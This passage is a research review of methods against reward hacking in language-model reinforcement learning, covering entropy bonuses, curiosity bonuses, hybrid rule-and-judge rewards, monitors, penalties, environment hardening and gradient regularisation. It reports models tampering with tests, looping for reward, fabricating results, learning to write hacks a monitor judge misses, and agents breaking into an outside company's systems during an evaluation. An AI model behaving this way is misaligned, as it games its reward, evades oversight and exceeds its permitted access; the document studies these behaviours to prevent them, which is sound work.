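The best theoretical case for using an entropy bonus against reward hacking comes from work on robustness. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) showed that a policy trained with an entropy bonus on one reward function also has the best worst-case performance across a set of reward functions. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) extended this to changes in the environment and suggested that the result on rewards may help when a reward is learned or badly specified.

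For a single choice among actions, the result on rewards comes down to an inequality. Let $r$ be the proxy reward and $r^*$ the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \lambda H(\pi) - \lambda \ln \sum_a e^{(r(a) - r^*(a))/\lambda}$$

Training maximises the first two terms on the right, which raises the guaranteed true reward. The last term lowers this guarantee to account for the proxy's errors. It is at least as large as the proxy's biggest overestimate of any action, even one the policy rarely takes.

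That makes the guarantee nearly useless against an exploit. In the two-strategy example, suppose the true reward is 0 for the exploit and 0.8 for the honest solution. The first two terms sum to 1.013 and the last is 1.000, so the theorem guarantees a true reward of at least 0.013. The policy actually earns 0.095, because it chooses the honest solution 12% of the time, while an honest policy would earn 0.8. The theorem is useful when the proxy is slightly wrong about many actions, but reward hacking usually involves a proxy that is very wrong about a few.

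Eysenbach and Levine's robot example has the same limitation. They trained a robot to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle after training. The policy trained with the entropy bonus had learned many routes, some of which avoided the obstacle, while the policy trained without the bonus nearly always hit it. But the obstacle was absent during training, whereas an exploit is present from the start and often earns more reward than the alternatives, so training moves the policy towards it. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that robustness appears only at relatively large entropy coefficients, and large coefficients destabilise long text.

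### Agents in small grid puzzles

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests an entropy bonus on agents that hack their reward. The paper converts AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, into text. The agent sees the grid, knows its own symbol and the four possible moves, and has up to 50 steps, but it isn't told the goal. In some puzzles, the observed reward that trains the agent differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers want.

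They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four puzzles, using GRPO:

- Boat Race is a small version of the boat game described earlier. Arrow tiles give reward when the agent crosses them in the right direction. The designers want laps, but the agent can also step back and forth over one arrow.
- Absent Supervisor has a shortcut that costs points only when a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to avoid it either way.
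- Island Navigation requires the agent to reach a goal without stepping into water.
- Distributional Shift tests the agent on a different layout from the one it trained on.

In the last two puzzles, the observed and hidden rewards are the same. The table shows the larger models' results on the first two puzzles. The scores after training are approximate.

| Puzzle | Parameters | Observed, before | Hidden, before | Observed, after | Hidden, after |
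|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | 7 billion | −24.2 | −23.1 | +22 | near 0 |
| Boat Race | 14 billion | −35.2 | −28.7 | +22 | near 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion | −50.0 | −56.0 | +25 | +10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | −62.5 | −62.5 | +40 | +25 |

The 7-billion-parameter result on Absent Supervisor is based on two of three seeds because the third stalled. Çağatan and Zhao also had to stop the 14-billion-parameter runs on these two puzzles before they converged, because of budget limits.

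Training clearly opened a gap between observed and hidden reward, and on Boat Race the agents settled into the back-and-forth loop at every size. Hidden reward rose in all four rows of Çağatan and Zhao's figures, which does not fit their statement that training failed to improve it. But it rose less than observed reward and, on Boat Race, ended far below the roughly 50 that full laps would earn.

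Entropy regularisation ought to do well here, because in two of the puzzles the intended strategy earns at least as much reward as the unwanted one. On Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without any training on the puzzles and earned 24.1 in observed reward, slightly more than looping earns. On Island Navigation, the smaller models learned to walk into the water because ending an attempt early loses fewer points than wandering around, but reaching the goal earns about 45. In either puzzle, an agent that found the better strategy would not have gained reward by switching back.

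An entropy coefficient of 0.01 did not help. The agents converged on the same strategies as before in every puzzle except Distributional Shift, where ordinary training already worked. A coefficient of 0.1 produced incoherent output and large negative rewards.

Other ways to encourage exploration failed too. When prompted to consider unvisited areas and question the obvious move, the agent explored more at first on Absent Supervisor, but it still found the shortcut and converged on it, though later than before. Showing the agent its last ten steps instead of two made no difference, and neither did Feng and colleagues' method of comparing actions taken from the same state.

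### Random tokens and committed attempts

Çağatan and Zhao think the bonus failed because it varies individual tokens, while finding the honest strategy requires an agent to stick with an alternative for a whole attempt. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a lap needs seven forward moves in a row, and the looping agent moves forward 10% of the time. It would complete the sequence about once in ten million attempts. If a bonus raised the chance of moving forward to 30%, it would still succeed only about once in 4,600. An agent that decided once per attempt, with a 10% chance of choosing a lap and keeping to it, would succeed about once in ten.

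This would explain the result, but the experiment is too limited to be conclusive. Çağatan and Zhao tried only two coefficients, one ten times the other, so a useful value could lie between them. They published no curves for these runs and did not report policy entropy, so it is unclear whether the smaller bonus made the agents noticeably more random. They also don't say which model sizes they used.

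Two settings made discovery harder. GRPO compared only four attempts at a time, so an agent that found the honest strategy in 5% of its attempts would have had no honest attempt in 81% of its groups. The training objective also included a KL penalty that pulled the agent toward the original model, which had scored near the floor on every puzzle. The penalty's coefficient was 0.01, the same as that of the smaller entropy bonus. The study therefore shows that a standard bonus was not enough for these agents, but leaves open whether a better-designed one could be.

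### Counting loopholes in simulated regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the opposite worry, that exploration uncovers exploits. The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of these, they took real regulations, removed the amendments that had later closed known loopholes, and checked whether training would rediscover the loopholes.

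The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion parameters), read the rules and the scoring criteria and wrote plans for scoring well, with no instruction to look for loopholes. It wrote six plans in each of ten training rounds, or 60 for each regulation. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, translated each plan into a fixed list of actions and calculated the score. After each round, the system added a rule to the prompt for each successful loophole strategy, closing that loophole.

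Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of the removed amendments for which at least one plan exploited the matching loophole. A judge model decided which plans matched and agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 pairs. Training recovered 61% of the amendments on average, compared with 54% from sampling 60 plans from the untrained model. The model could therefore already produce most of these strategies before training, which added a little.

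They then tried several training settings as defences on three of the regulations, covering insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. Lower recall means the defence worked better.

| Setting | Values tried | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| No defence (temperature 1) | | 0.70 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.5 | 0.57, 0.67, 0.70, 0.80 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.63, 0.73, 0.67 |
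| KL coefficient | 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.73, 0.67, 0.73 |

Every score for a single regulation is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests that each regulation had ten amendments. If so, the undefended policy found 21 of 30 loopholes, and the three entropy settings found 19, 22 and 20. These differences are too small to be meaningful, and so are those for the KL penalty. Temperature made a bigger difference, from 17 loopholes at 0.3 to 24 at 1.5, and recall never fell as temperature rose. This is reasonable evidence that more varied sampling finds more loopholes, though it comes from only three regulations.

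The entropy bonus may have done so little because each run made only ten updates. The sampler also restricted each choice to at most the 20 most likely tokens, which would hide any probability that the bonus gave to unlikely ones. That could be why a coefficient of 0.1 was harmless here but ruined the output in the gridworlds.

Recall also measures something different from the gridworld scores. A loophole counts as found once a single plan uses it, so more varied plans will tend to find more loopholes almost by definition. Recall does not show how often the finished policy exploits a loophole, or whether a less varied policy would have exploited the same one every time. These experiments therefore test the discovery of loopholes, but not whether exploration stops a policy from settling on an exploit.

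Changing the reward hardly helped either. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring criteria by factors from 0 to 20 across all 32 regulations. With larger penalties, the policy took longer to find its first loophole, but the total number it found changed little.

### When the policy never finds the exploit

If exploration can lead a policy to an exploit, some policies should be free of reward hacking only because they never found an exploit. The results in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this. The paper turns the Countdown number puzzle into a small programming task, in which the model can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files that define and test it. The tests supply the proxy reward, and a separate program checks the arithmetic, so the researchers know exactly how often a model cheats.

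Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, while the others got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models that had not learned to cheat on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. When reinforcement learning resumed, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at between 80% and 90%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, so a few examples are not always enough. Besides showing the models how to cheat, fine-tuning could also have changed what they were inclined to do.

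A rough calculation shows how much exploration could matter for a rare exploit. Training covered 4,000 puzzles five times, which makes 160,000 attempts if we assume eight attempts per puzzle each time. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would appear in about 15% of such training runs. If an entropy bonus made the exploit ten times as likely per attempt, it would appear in about 80% of them. One success can be enough for training to start reinforcing it.

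Another result from the same study points the other way. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96.3% of cases when it always chose the most likely token and in 85.0% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. Nearly all of this cheating took the same form, and randomness seems to have sometimes disrupted this fixed pattern. However, the model did not necessarily solve the puzzles on which it wasn't counted as cheating, since some of its attempts to cheat may have failed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered a different exploit by itself, cheated about 60% of the time with either method.

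### Curiosity bonuses and their cap

Unlike an entropy bonus, a curiosity bonus depends on the tokens that the policy actually wrote. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for curiosity-driven exploration, give a response $o$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$ a bonus equal to its average surprise:

$$B(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

If the policy simply collected this bonus, it could earn reward for strange and useless text. Dai and colleagues recognise that this would itself be reward hacking, so they cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward $r$:

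$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ scales the bonus, $\kappa$ sets the cap and $\omega_t$ is a weight that shrinks during training. With $\kappa = 3$ and $\omega_t = 1$, a correct answer worth 1 can rise to at most 1.33. A wrong answer worth −1 can rise only to −0.67, so it stays negative. If wrong answers are worth 0, they get no bonus.

On mathematics problems, the method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%. It also raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 41.9% to 48.5%, which suggests that the model found more solutions to hard problems. The gain in average accuracy depended on removing the bonus later in training. When the bonus's weight stayed constant, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as without it.

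The cap prevents the policy from gaming the curiosity bonus, but it does not correct flaws in the task reward. If the verifier accepts an exploit, the exploit counts as correct and qualifies for the largest bonus. Dai and colleagues prove that, among correct answers, the most surprising ones gain the most relative probability, and a newly found exploit is likely to be surprising. Suppose all four attempts at a problem pass, three with ordinary solutions that each receive a reward of 1.1 and one with a new exploit that receives 1.33. GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of 1.73 and each ordinary solution −0.58. If the exploit were already common and an ordinary solution rare, the same mechanism would reinforce the ordinary solution. Dai and colleagues did not test for exploits, so the size of either effect is unknown.

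### Methods that restrict the policy instead

Some of the more encouraging results on reward hacking come from constraining training, which is close to the opposite of encouraging exploration. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise large gradients, which steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. They argue that reward models are more accurate for such policies, and report that the method stopped a policy from hacking a judge model in mathematics. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, allow updates only in directions taken from training without hacking. This delayed the use of shortcuts in mathematics, but developers need hacking-free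 training to get those directions.

These results are a reason to be wary of entropy bonuses when the reward comes from a trained model. Learned rewards, unlike exact checkers, are least reliable on unfamiliar text, and a strong bonus makes the model produce such text. In one example from *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a plain bonus made the model's choice of first token almost uniform, and many of the most likely tokens were meaningless.

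### An experiment that could decide between the arguments

The evidence leans against entropy regularisation reducing reward hacking, but mostly because the entropy bonus had no visible effect in two small tests. The argument that it makes hacking worse relies on results about sampling temperature and about models that did not hack until someone showed them an exploit. A better experiment would vary entropy directly and record both the exploits the policy finds and the behaviour it settles on.

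Countdown-Code would suit this well because its true reward is exact and takes little compute. Researchers could train one model at several target entropies, using a self-adjusting entropy bonus restricted to plausible tokens so that the text stays coherent. They would also vary how easy each strategy is to find by changing the difficulty of the puzzles and by including either no cheating examples or a few in the fine-tuning data. Difficulty seems to matter, since *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models in text games and found that most hacked more as the tasks got harder.

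For every run, the researchers should record when the first honest solution and the first exploit appear, how often the final policy cheats, and how many puzzles it solves without cheating. If exploration protects a policy, higher entropy should reduce cheating most on hard puzzles when the model already knows the exploit. If exploration mainly uncovers exploits, which could be true at the same time, higher entropy should increase the share of runs that end in cheating when the model has seen no examples of them.

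Honest solutions and exploits both earn a reward of 1 in this task. The formula for the best policy therefore also implies that, with enough training, the entropy bonus should favour whichever strategy has more variants, counting both reasoning text and code. The researchers could test this by blocking all but one way of tampering with the files. They would need a comparison group with no bonus and more attempts per puzzle, since extra sampling also finds rare strategies. They would also need at least five runs per setting, because a single chance discovery can determine a run's outcome.

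## Whether combined rewards reduce reward hacking

Hybrid rewards might reduce reward hacking in three ways. A rule could limit how far a policy can exploit a learned score, a learned judge could catch a policy that exploits a rule, and extra penalties could remove exploits that developers already know about. HERO's accuracy results don't show whether any of these happens, because a policy can become more accurate on average and still exploit its reward.

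### Rules as a limit on learned scores

The most direct evidence that a rule can limit reward hacking comes from Fan and colleagues, who found that the reasoning score rose much more slowly when only programs that passed the tests could receive it.

Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the rule matters a great deal. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school-level word problems, with a format reward plus a score for correctness. When a rule checked correctness, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 37.5% to 72.9%. When a language model of the same size judged correctness instead, accuracy fell to 1.9%, although the judge had access to the right answer. The format reward seems to have stayed in place in both cases, but it didn't prevent the model from exploiting the judge, because it didn't test whether the answer was right.

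A rule offers little protection against reward hacking if the learned score can overrule it. Huang and colleagues' policy exploited a trained verifier that could accept answers the rule had rejected. Combining the two therefore seems to reduce reward hacking when the rule checks the result itself and its rejections are final, but then the learned score can't give credit for correct answers that the rule rejects.

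### Judges as a check on rules

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested the second claim by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty scoring rule. A solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, but it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. A 235-billion-parameter judge model read the solutions, and training penalised those it flagged.

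Across ten seeds, most runs still ended in reward hacking. The trained models solved slightly more problems than the original model, but far fewer than a model trained without the loophole. The policy had learned to write its hacks in forms that the judge tended to miss.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by reversing the correct verdict at random in 10% or 30% of cases. These monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as the real judge, even when the judge had been more accurate before training. Random errors follow no pattern, so the policy can't learn to trigger them.

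The rewards show why a judge can work at first and fail later. With the simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, a hack earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The first figure fits a scheme in which a hack that the monitor catches keeps the 0.5 points for compiling. If the monitor misses a share $q$ of the hacks, a hack then earns

$$0.5 + 3q$$

This exceeds 1.25 once $q$ passes 25%. Honesty is the better choice at the start of training, when the judge misses 10% of hacks, but it loses that advantage if the policy learns to fool the judge a quarter of the time.

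This failure can be avoided. On two other tasks, where the model could earn reward by flattering patients or inventing biographical facts, redesigned monitors sometimes kept the level of hacking the same as before training. Penalties that gave the model more information about the monitor suppressed hacking more strongly, but the model also more often learned to evade the monitor under them.

Judging an agent's work is harder than judging a single program because the work is longer. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 coding trajectories with an average of 26 messages each. A language model wrote the trajectories and three software engineers reviewed them. Hacks appear in 268 of the trajectories and cover 54 types, such as modifying a test or relaxing a time limit instead of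 speeding up the code.

The best of six models from January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% when it was shown one trajectory at a time and 63% when it was shown several together. This measure is a macro F1 score, which combines missed hacks and false alarms and averages the results for hacked and clean trajectories, so it is not the share of hacks caught. On this mix of trajectories, flipping a coin would score about 50%. A detector that never raised a false alarm would score 45% if it caught about 12% of the hacks, and 63% if it caught about 35%. Another of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, raised no false alarms but missed very many hacks when it was shown trajectories one at a time. Newer models may do better.

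The gain from seeing several trajectories together is promising for GRPO, which already samples attempts in groups. But the models also did better when more of the group was clean. As a policy settles on an exploit, more of the attempts in each group will be hacks, so the comparison would become less useful as hacking became more common.

Deshpande and colleagues also found that the models were much better at identifying mechanical hacks, such as changes to tests, than hacks that depend on context, such as using leaked information. Rules can prevent many mechanical hacks, for instance by making test files read-only. A judge would be most useful for catching the context-dependent hacks, but it tends to misjudge them.

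### Why adding scorers helps only if their errors differ

Suppose two scorers each wrongly accept 10% of a policy's outputs, and an output must satisfy both to earn a reward. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of outputs. If they have the same blind spot, both are wrong on 10%, and the second scorer adds nothing. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors, the share is

$$0.1^2 + \rho \times 0.1 \times 0.9$$

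A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than half the error rate of a single scorer.

Training makes these shared errors matter more. Suppose the policy also solves the task correctly in 5% of attempts, and training only concentrates it on outputs that earn the reward. The trained policy's hacking rate would then equal the share of accepted outputs that are exploits, which is about 17% if the scorers' errors are independent and 67% if they miss exactly the same exploits.

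Real training can differ from this calculation in either direction. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a small experiment on single-digit multiplication with a verifier that accepts certain wrong answers. With the rate of false acceptance held fixed, the more problems a wrong answer was accepted on, the less training suppressed it, and an answer accepted on every problem was not suppressed at all. A 1% error rate could therefore be more dangerous if it comes from one trick that always works than if it comes from many unrelated mistakes.

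Averaging the scores of several judges has the same weakness. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for $J$ judges whose errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Here $\bar e$ is the error of the average score. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.7 independent judges would, and averaging a hundred reduces it only as much as about two would.

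Afrin and Shihab then consider a system that samples $K$ responses and picks the one with the highest average score. They show that, leaving aside any constant bias on the prompt, the winning score exceeds the response's true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, where $v$ measures the spread of the average error. If $v$ equals the variance above, going from eight candidates to 1,000 raises this limit for the hundred judges from 1.4σ to 2.6σ, so errors can affect the choice more in a larger search. The result assumes that the judges' errors keep the same statistical properties throughout the search, which is not true when a policy is learning to exploit them.

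Comparing judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates a confident tone by the same amount, their scores look exactly like those of accurate judges scoring better answers. Afrin and Shihab prove that finding such an error requires outside information or further assumptions. To measure it, they favour two different kinds of check, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge. The same reasoning is the best argument for hybrid rewards over panels of judges, since an answer checker and a language model are unlikely to fail on the same outputs. The argument is weaker when a language model wrote the checker's rule.

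*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that averaging several reward models reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models made some of the same mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their models differed in pre-training than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

Three of the best models on TRACE agreed on 91% of trajectories. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong at most about 5% of the time to produce that much agreement, and their detection scores are too low for that. Their errors therefore overlap, so using two of these models together would catch few more hacks than using one.

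Using a better judge can reduce reward hacking more than adding another one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Both graded answers against written criteria, and a separate panel of models checked the grades. With the weaker judge, the training reward rose much faster than the panel's score. With the stronger judge, the two stayed close, but the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the judge newly credited during training. If the panel misses some of the same errors as the judge, the real figure is higher.

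### Penalties for known exploits

The third claim has been put to a small test in medicine.

 

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to answer multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The prompt told the models to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. The researchers wanted to stop two behaviours: stating the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, and writing the reasoning outside its tags. Their reward was

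$$R = R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

$R_{\text{binary}}$ is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. A small language model measures how closely the reasoning resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is", and $P_{\text{answer}}$ equals this similarity if it exceeds a threshold. $P_{\text{structural}}$ is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning section. A correct answer with a similarity of 0.9 and no other fault would earn $1 - 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.55$.

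Training used 1,000 questions from MedQA. The table gives accuracy and the rate of the two behaviours, in per cent, on 200 other MedQA questions and 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a different benchmark.

| Model | Version | MedQA accuracy | MedQA hacking | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | original | 41 | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama | fine-tuned | 41 | 11 | 20 | 32 |
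| Llama | fine-tuned, with penalties | 42 | 6 | 15 | 36 |
| Qwen | original | 10 | 60 | 12 | 57 |
| Qwen | fine-tuned | 34 | 23 | 19 | 45 |
| Qwen | fine-tuned, with penalties | 40 | 5 | 19 | 20 |

Hacking was clearly lower in Qwen with the penalties, on both sets of questions. In Llama, fine-tuning had increased hacking on MedQA, and the penalties offset only part of that increase. On the unfamiliar questions, hacking in Llama rose from 32% to 36%, a difference of eight questions that may be due to chance. Tarek and Beheshti describe the fine-tuned versions both as trained on formatted examples and as trained with a plain correctness reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the penalties produced.

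The study does not test unforeseen exploits. It measures hacking with the same phrase list and word count that it uses to set the penalties, so a model that avoided the listed phrases but still skipped the reasoning would count as improved. Human raters preferred the penalised Llama's responses to the original model's, but they did not compare them with responses from the model fine-tuned without penalties.

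Whether a short list of penalties is enough depends partly on how training on some exploits affects a model's use of others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on some of 26 types of programming exploit and tested them on the others. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models became more likely to use exploits they had not trained on, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to hack. A model that learns one exploit before the penalties take effect may therefore try others that developers haven't listed. But penalising some exploits could also discourage the rest. Developers could find out which happens by leaving several known exploits off the penalty list and counting how often the model uses them after training.

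### Closing loopholes for agents

Developers can make an exploit impossible instead of penalising it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how much this helps with agents that use a command line, Python and files. The benchmark has four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps, which an agent can do separately or in a chain.

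Every task can be solved honestly but also has shortcuts. In one log task, an agent found a file with precomputed answers and copied them instead of searching the log. In another, an agent invented performance figures for a model it had never trained. A program outside the agent's sandbox recomputes the correct results, and fixed rules search the record of commands and file accesses for exploits.

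Exploit rates for 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pre-training, had a rate of 0.6%. Thaman describes V3's later training as mainly supervised, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement from rule-based rewards. The two models differ in their whole post-training, not just in their reward, so comparing them cannot show that training on rules alone encourages hacking. The comparison also does not test hybrid rewards. DeepSeek-R1, which learned partly from preference models, would have been informative, but it was not among the 13.

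Thaman then hardened the environment in four ways. The table shows the average exploit rate for each change alone and for all four together.

| Environment | Exploit rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 6.5 |
| Randomised file names or codes | 5.2 |
| Less access to files | 4.1 |
| Checks on each step | 4.4 |
| Protected grader and strict output formats | 3.8 |
| All four | 0.8 |

Task success hardly changed, at 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% after. If each of the four defences had removed its share of exploits independently, 1.3% would have remained. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that the defences cover different loopholes and complement each other, as two scorers with different errors would.

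The exact rates should be treated with caution. Thaman reports ten instances per task family, so even if all six steps count separately, the lowest possible rate above zero is 1.7%. Yet V3's published rate for one family is 0.4%. The environment was also hardened only for testing, so no model trained in it, where it could have learned new exploits over thousands of attempts.

All 13 models had higher exploit rates on harder versions of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%. The shortcuts stayed the same, but honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Wong and colleagues found a similar effect in training, where including easier problems reduced hacking. A combined reward that looks safe on easy tasks may therefore fail on difficult ones.

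Thaman's sandboxes had no network access, so the results do not cover attacks on outside systems. Such an attack happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wong and colleagues describe the break-in as an attempt to retrieve the evaluation's answer key. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

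### Gradient regularisation

Another approach leaves the reward alone and changes which solutions training favours. Ackermann and colleagues subtract a penalty for large gradients from the expected proxy reward $J$:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

The gradient's size measures how much the reward changes when the model's parameters change slightly, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the training program calculates the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, calculates the gradient again and uses the difference between the two. In one experiment, this added about 0.09 seconds to each update, compared with 7.4 seconds for generating the responses.

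A judge might give a wrong answer full marks only when it contains an odd arrangement of brackets. A small change in the policy can disturb the brackets and lose the reward, so the gradient around this exploit is large. A correct answer keeps its score when the wording changes, so the gradient around it is smaller. The penalty therefore favours the correct answer. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this argument for continuous actions, not for text, and assume that similar responses have similar true quality.

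The table compares the method to a KL penalty. For the learned reward, it shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's response to a reference response. For the other two rewards, it shows accuracy on GSM8K. All figures are percentages for Qwen2.5 models.

| Reward | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
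| Learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Learned reward model | 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Gradient regularisation had the best result in every row, and its advantage was largest with the judge. The GSM8K results for the smaller model are averages over three seeds. The results for the learned reward are less convincing, because GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the preferences that trained the reward model. A policy that exploits any bias in GPT-4.1 Nano would look better in this test.

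Even with gradient regularisation, the larger model scored 67.8% when trained with a judge, below the 72.9% achieved with the rule and no penalty. Where a reliable rule was available, using it helped more than making the judge harder to exploit.

The rule-based runs also show a problem with adding rewards together. Without regularisation, the smaller policy earned slightly more of the format reward but solved fewer problems. Ackermann and colleagues count this as a kind of reward hacking, although the policy didn't cheat on either reward and only learned to favour the easier format reward too much.

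Gradient regularisation could fail against an exploit that works in many forms. If a verifier accepts almost any gibberish, small changes to the gibberish do not lower the reward, so the penalty does not steer the policy away from it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method might even encourage hacking in such a case, though they did not observe this.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes a different restriction, a KL penalty that applies only to the model's predictions for the words of the prompt. This leaves the policy's responses free to change but keeps its processing of the task much the same. On three tasks, the penalty kept hacking below 3%, while standard training reached rates of up to 100%. The main advantage of this method and gradient regularisation over a list of penalties is that neither requires knowing the exploit in advance.

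## How the two tools interact, and their other side effects

Most experiments test entropy control and hybrid rewards separately. When a developer uses both, they affect each other most in uniform groups, where a rule-based reward gives no update and the policy changes only through other parts of the training signal.

### One group in which every attempt fails

Suppose the household agent opens one drawer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and all four attempts at the task fail. With a rule-based reward, the advantages are all zero. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) points out that zero advantages also occur with agents that call tools. An entropy bonus still produces a gradient, which is about −0.0002 on the likely drawer's logit for a coefficient of 0.001, using the derivative in the section on collapse. This pushes the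 agent slightly towards an even choice.

A hybrid reward replaces the zeros with the learned score's ranking. Under HERO, the four failures could get advantages of 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, as in the earlier example. If the judge's favourite attempt opened the likely drawer and its least favourite opened the other, the gradient on the likely drawer's logit is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big[1.41\,(1-0.8) - 1.41\,(0-0.8)\big] \approx 0.35$$

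| Training signal | Gradient on the likely drawer's logit | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 0 | unchanged |
| Rule and entropy bonus | −0.0002 | rises very slightly |
| Hybrid, judge prefers the likely drawer | +0.35 | falls |
| Hybrid, judge prefers the unlikely drawer | −0.35 | rises |

The learned score's push is about 1,600 times as strong as the bonus's, so it determines whether entropy rises or falls in this group. Entropy will probably fall if the judge and the policy learned from similar text and favour the same choices. It will rise if the judge correctly scores the agent's usual choice as the mistake. The bonus can still matter over a long run, because it always pushes towards equal probabilities, while the choices the judge favours may differ between groups.

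A KL penalty changes where the bonus leads. For a single choice with no reward update, the policy that maximises the bonus minus the penalty is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)^{\beta/(\lambda+\beta)}$$

This is the reference model sampled at a temperature of $1 + \lambda/\beta$. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.04$, the temperature is 1.025, so the policy drifts back to the reference model. With both at 0.01, as in Çağatan and Zhao's gridworld runs with the smaller bonus, the temperature is 2. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sampled 512 attempts per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to find MATH problems on which every attempt had the same result. On these problems, the KL penalty dominated the update.

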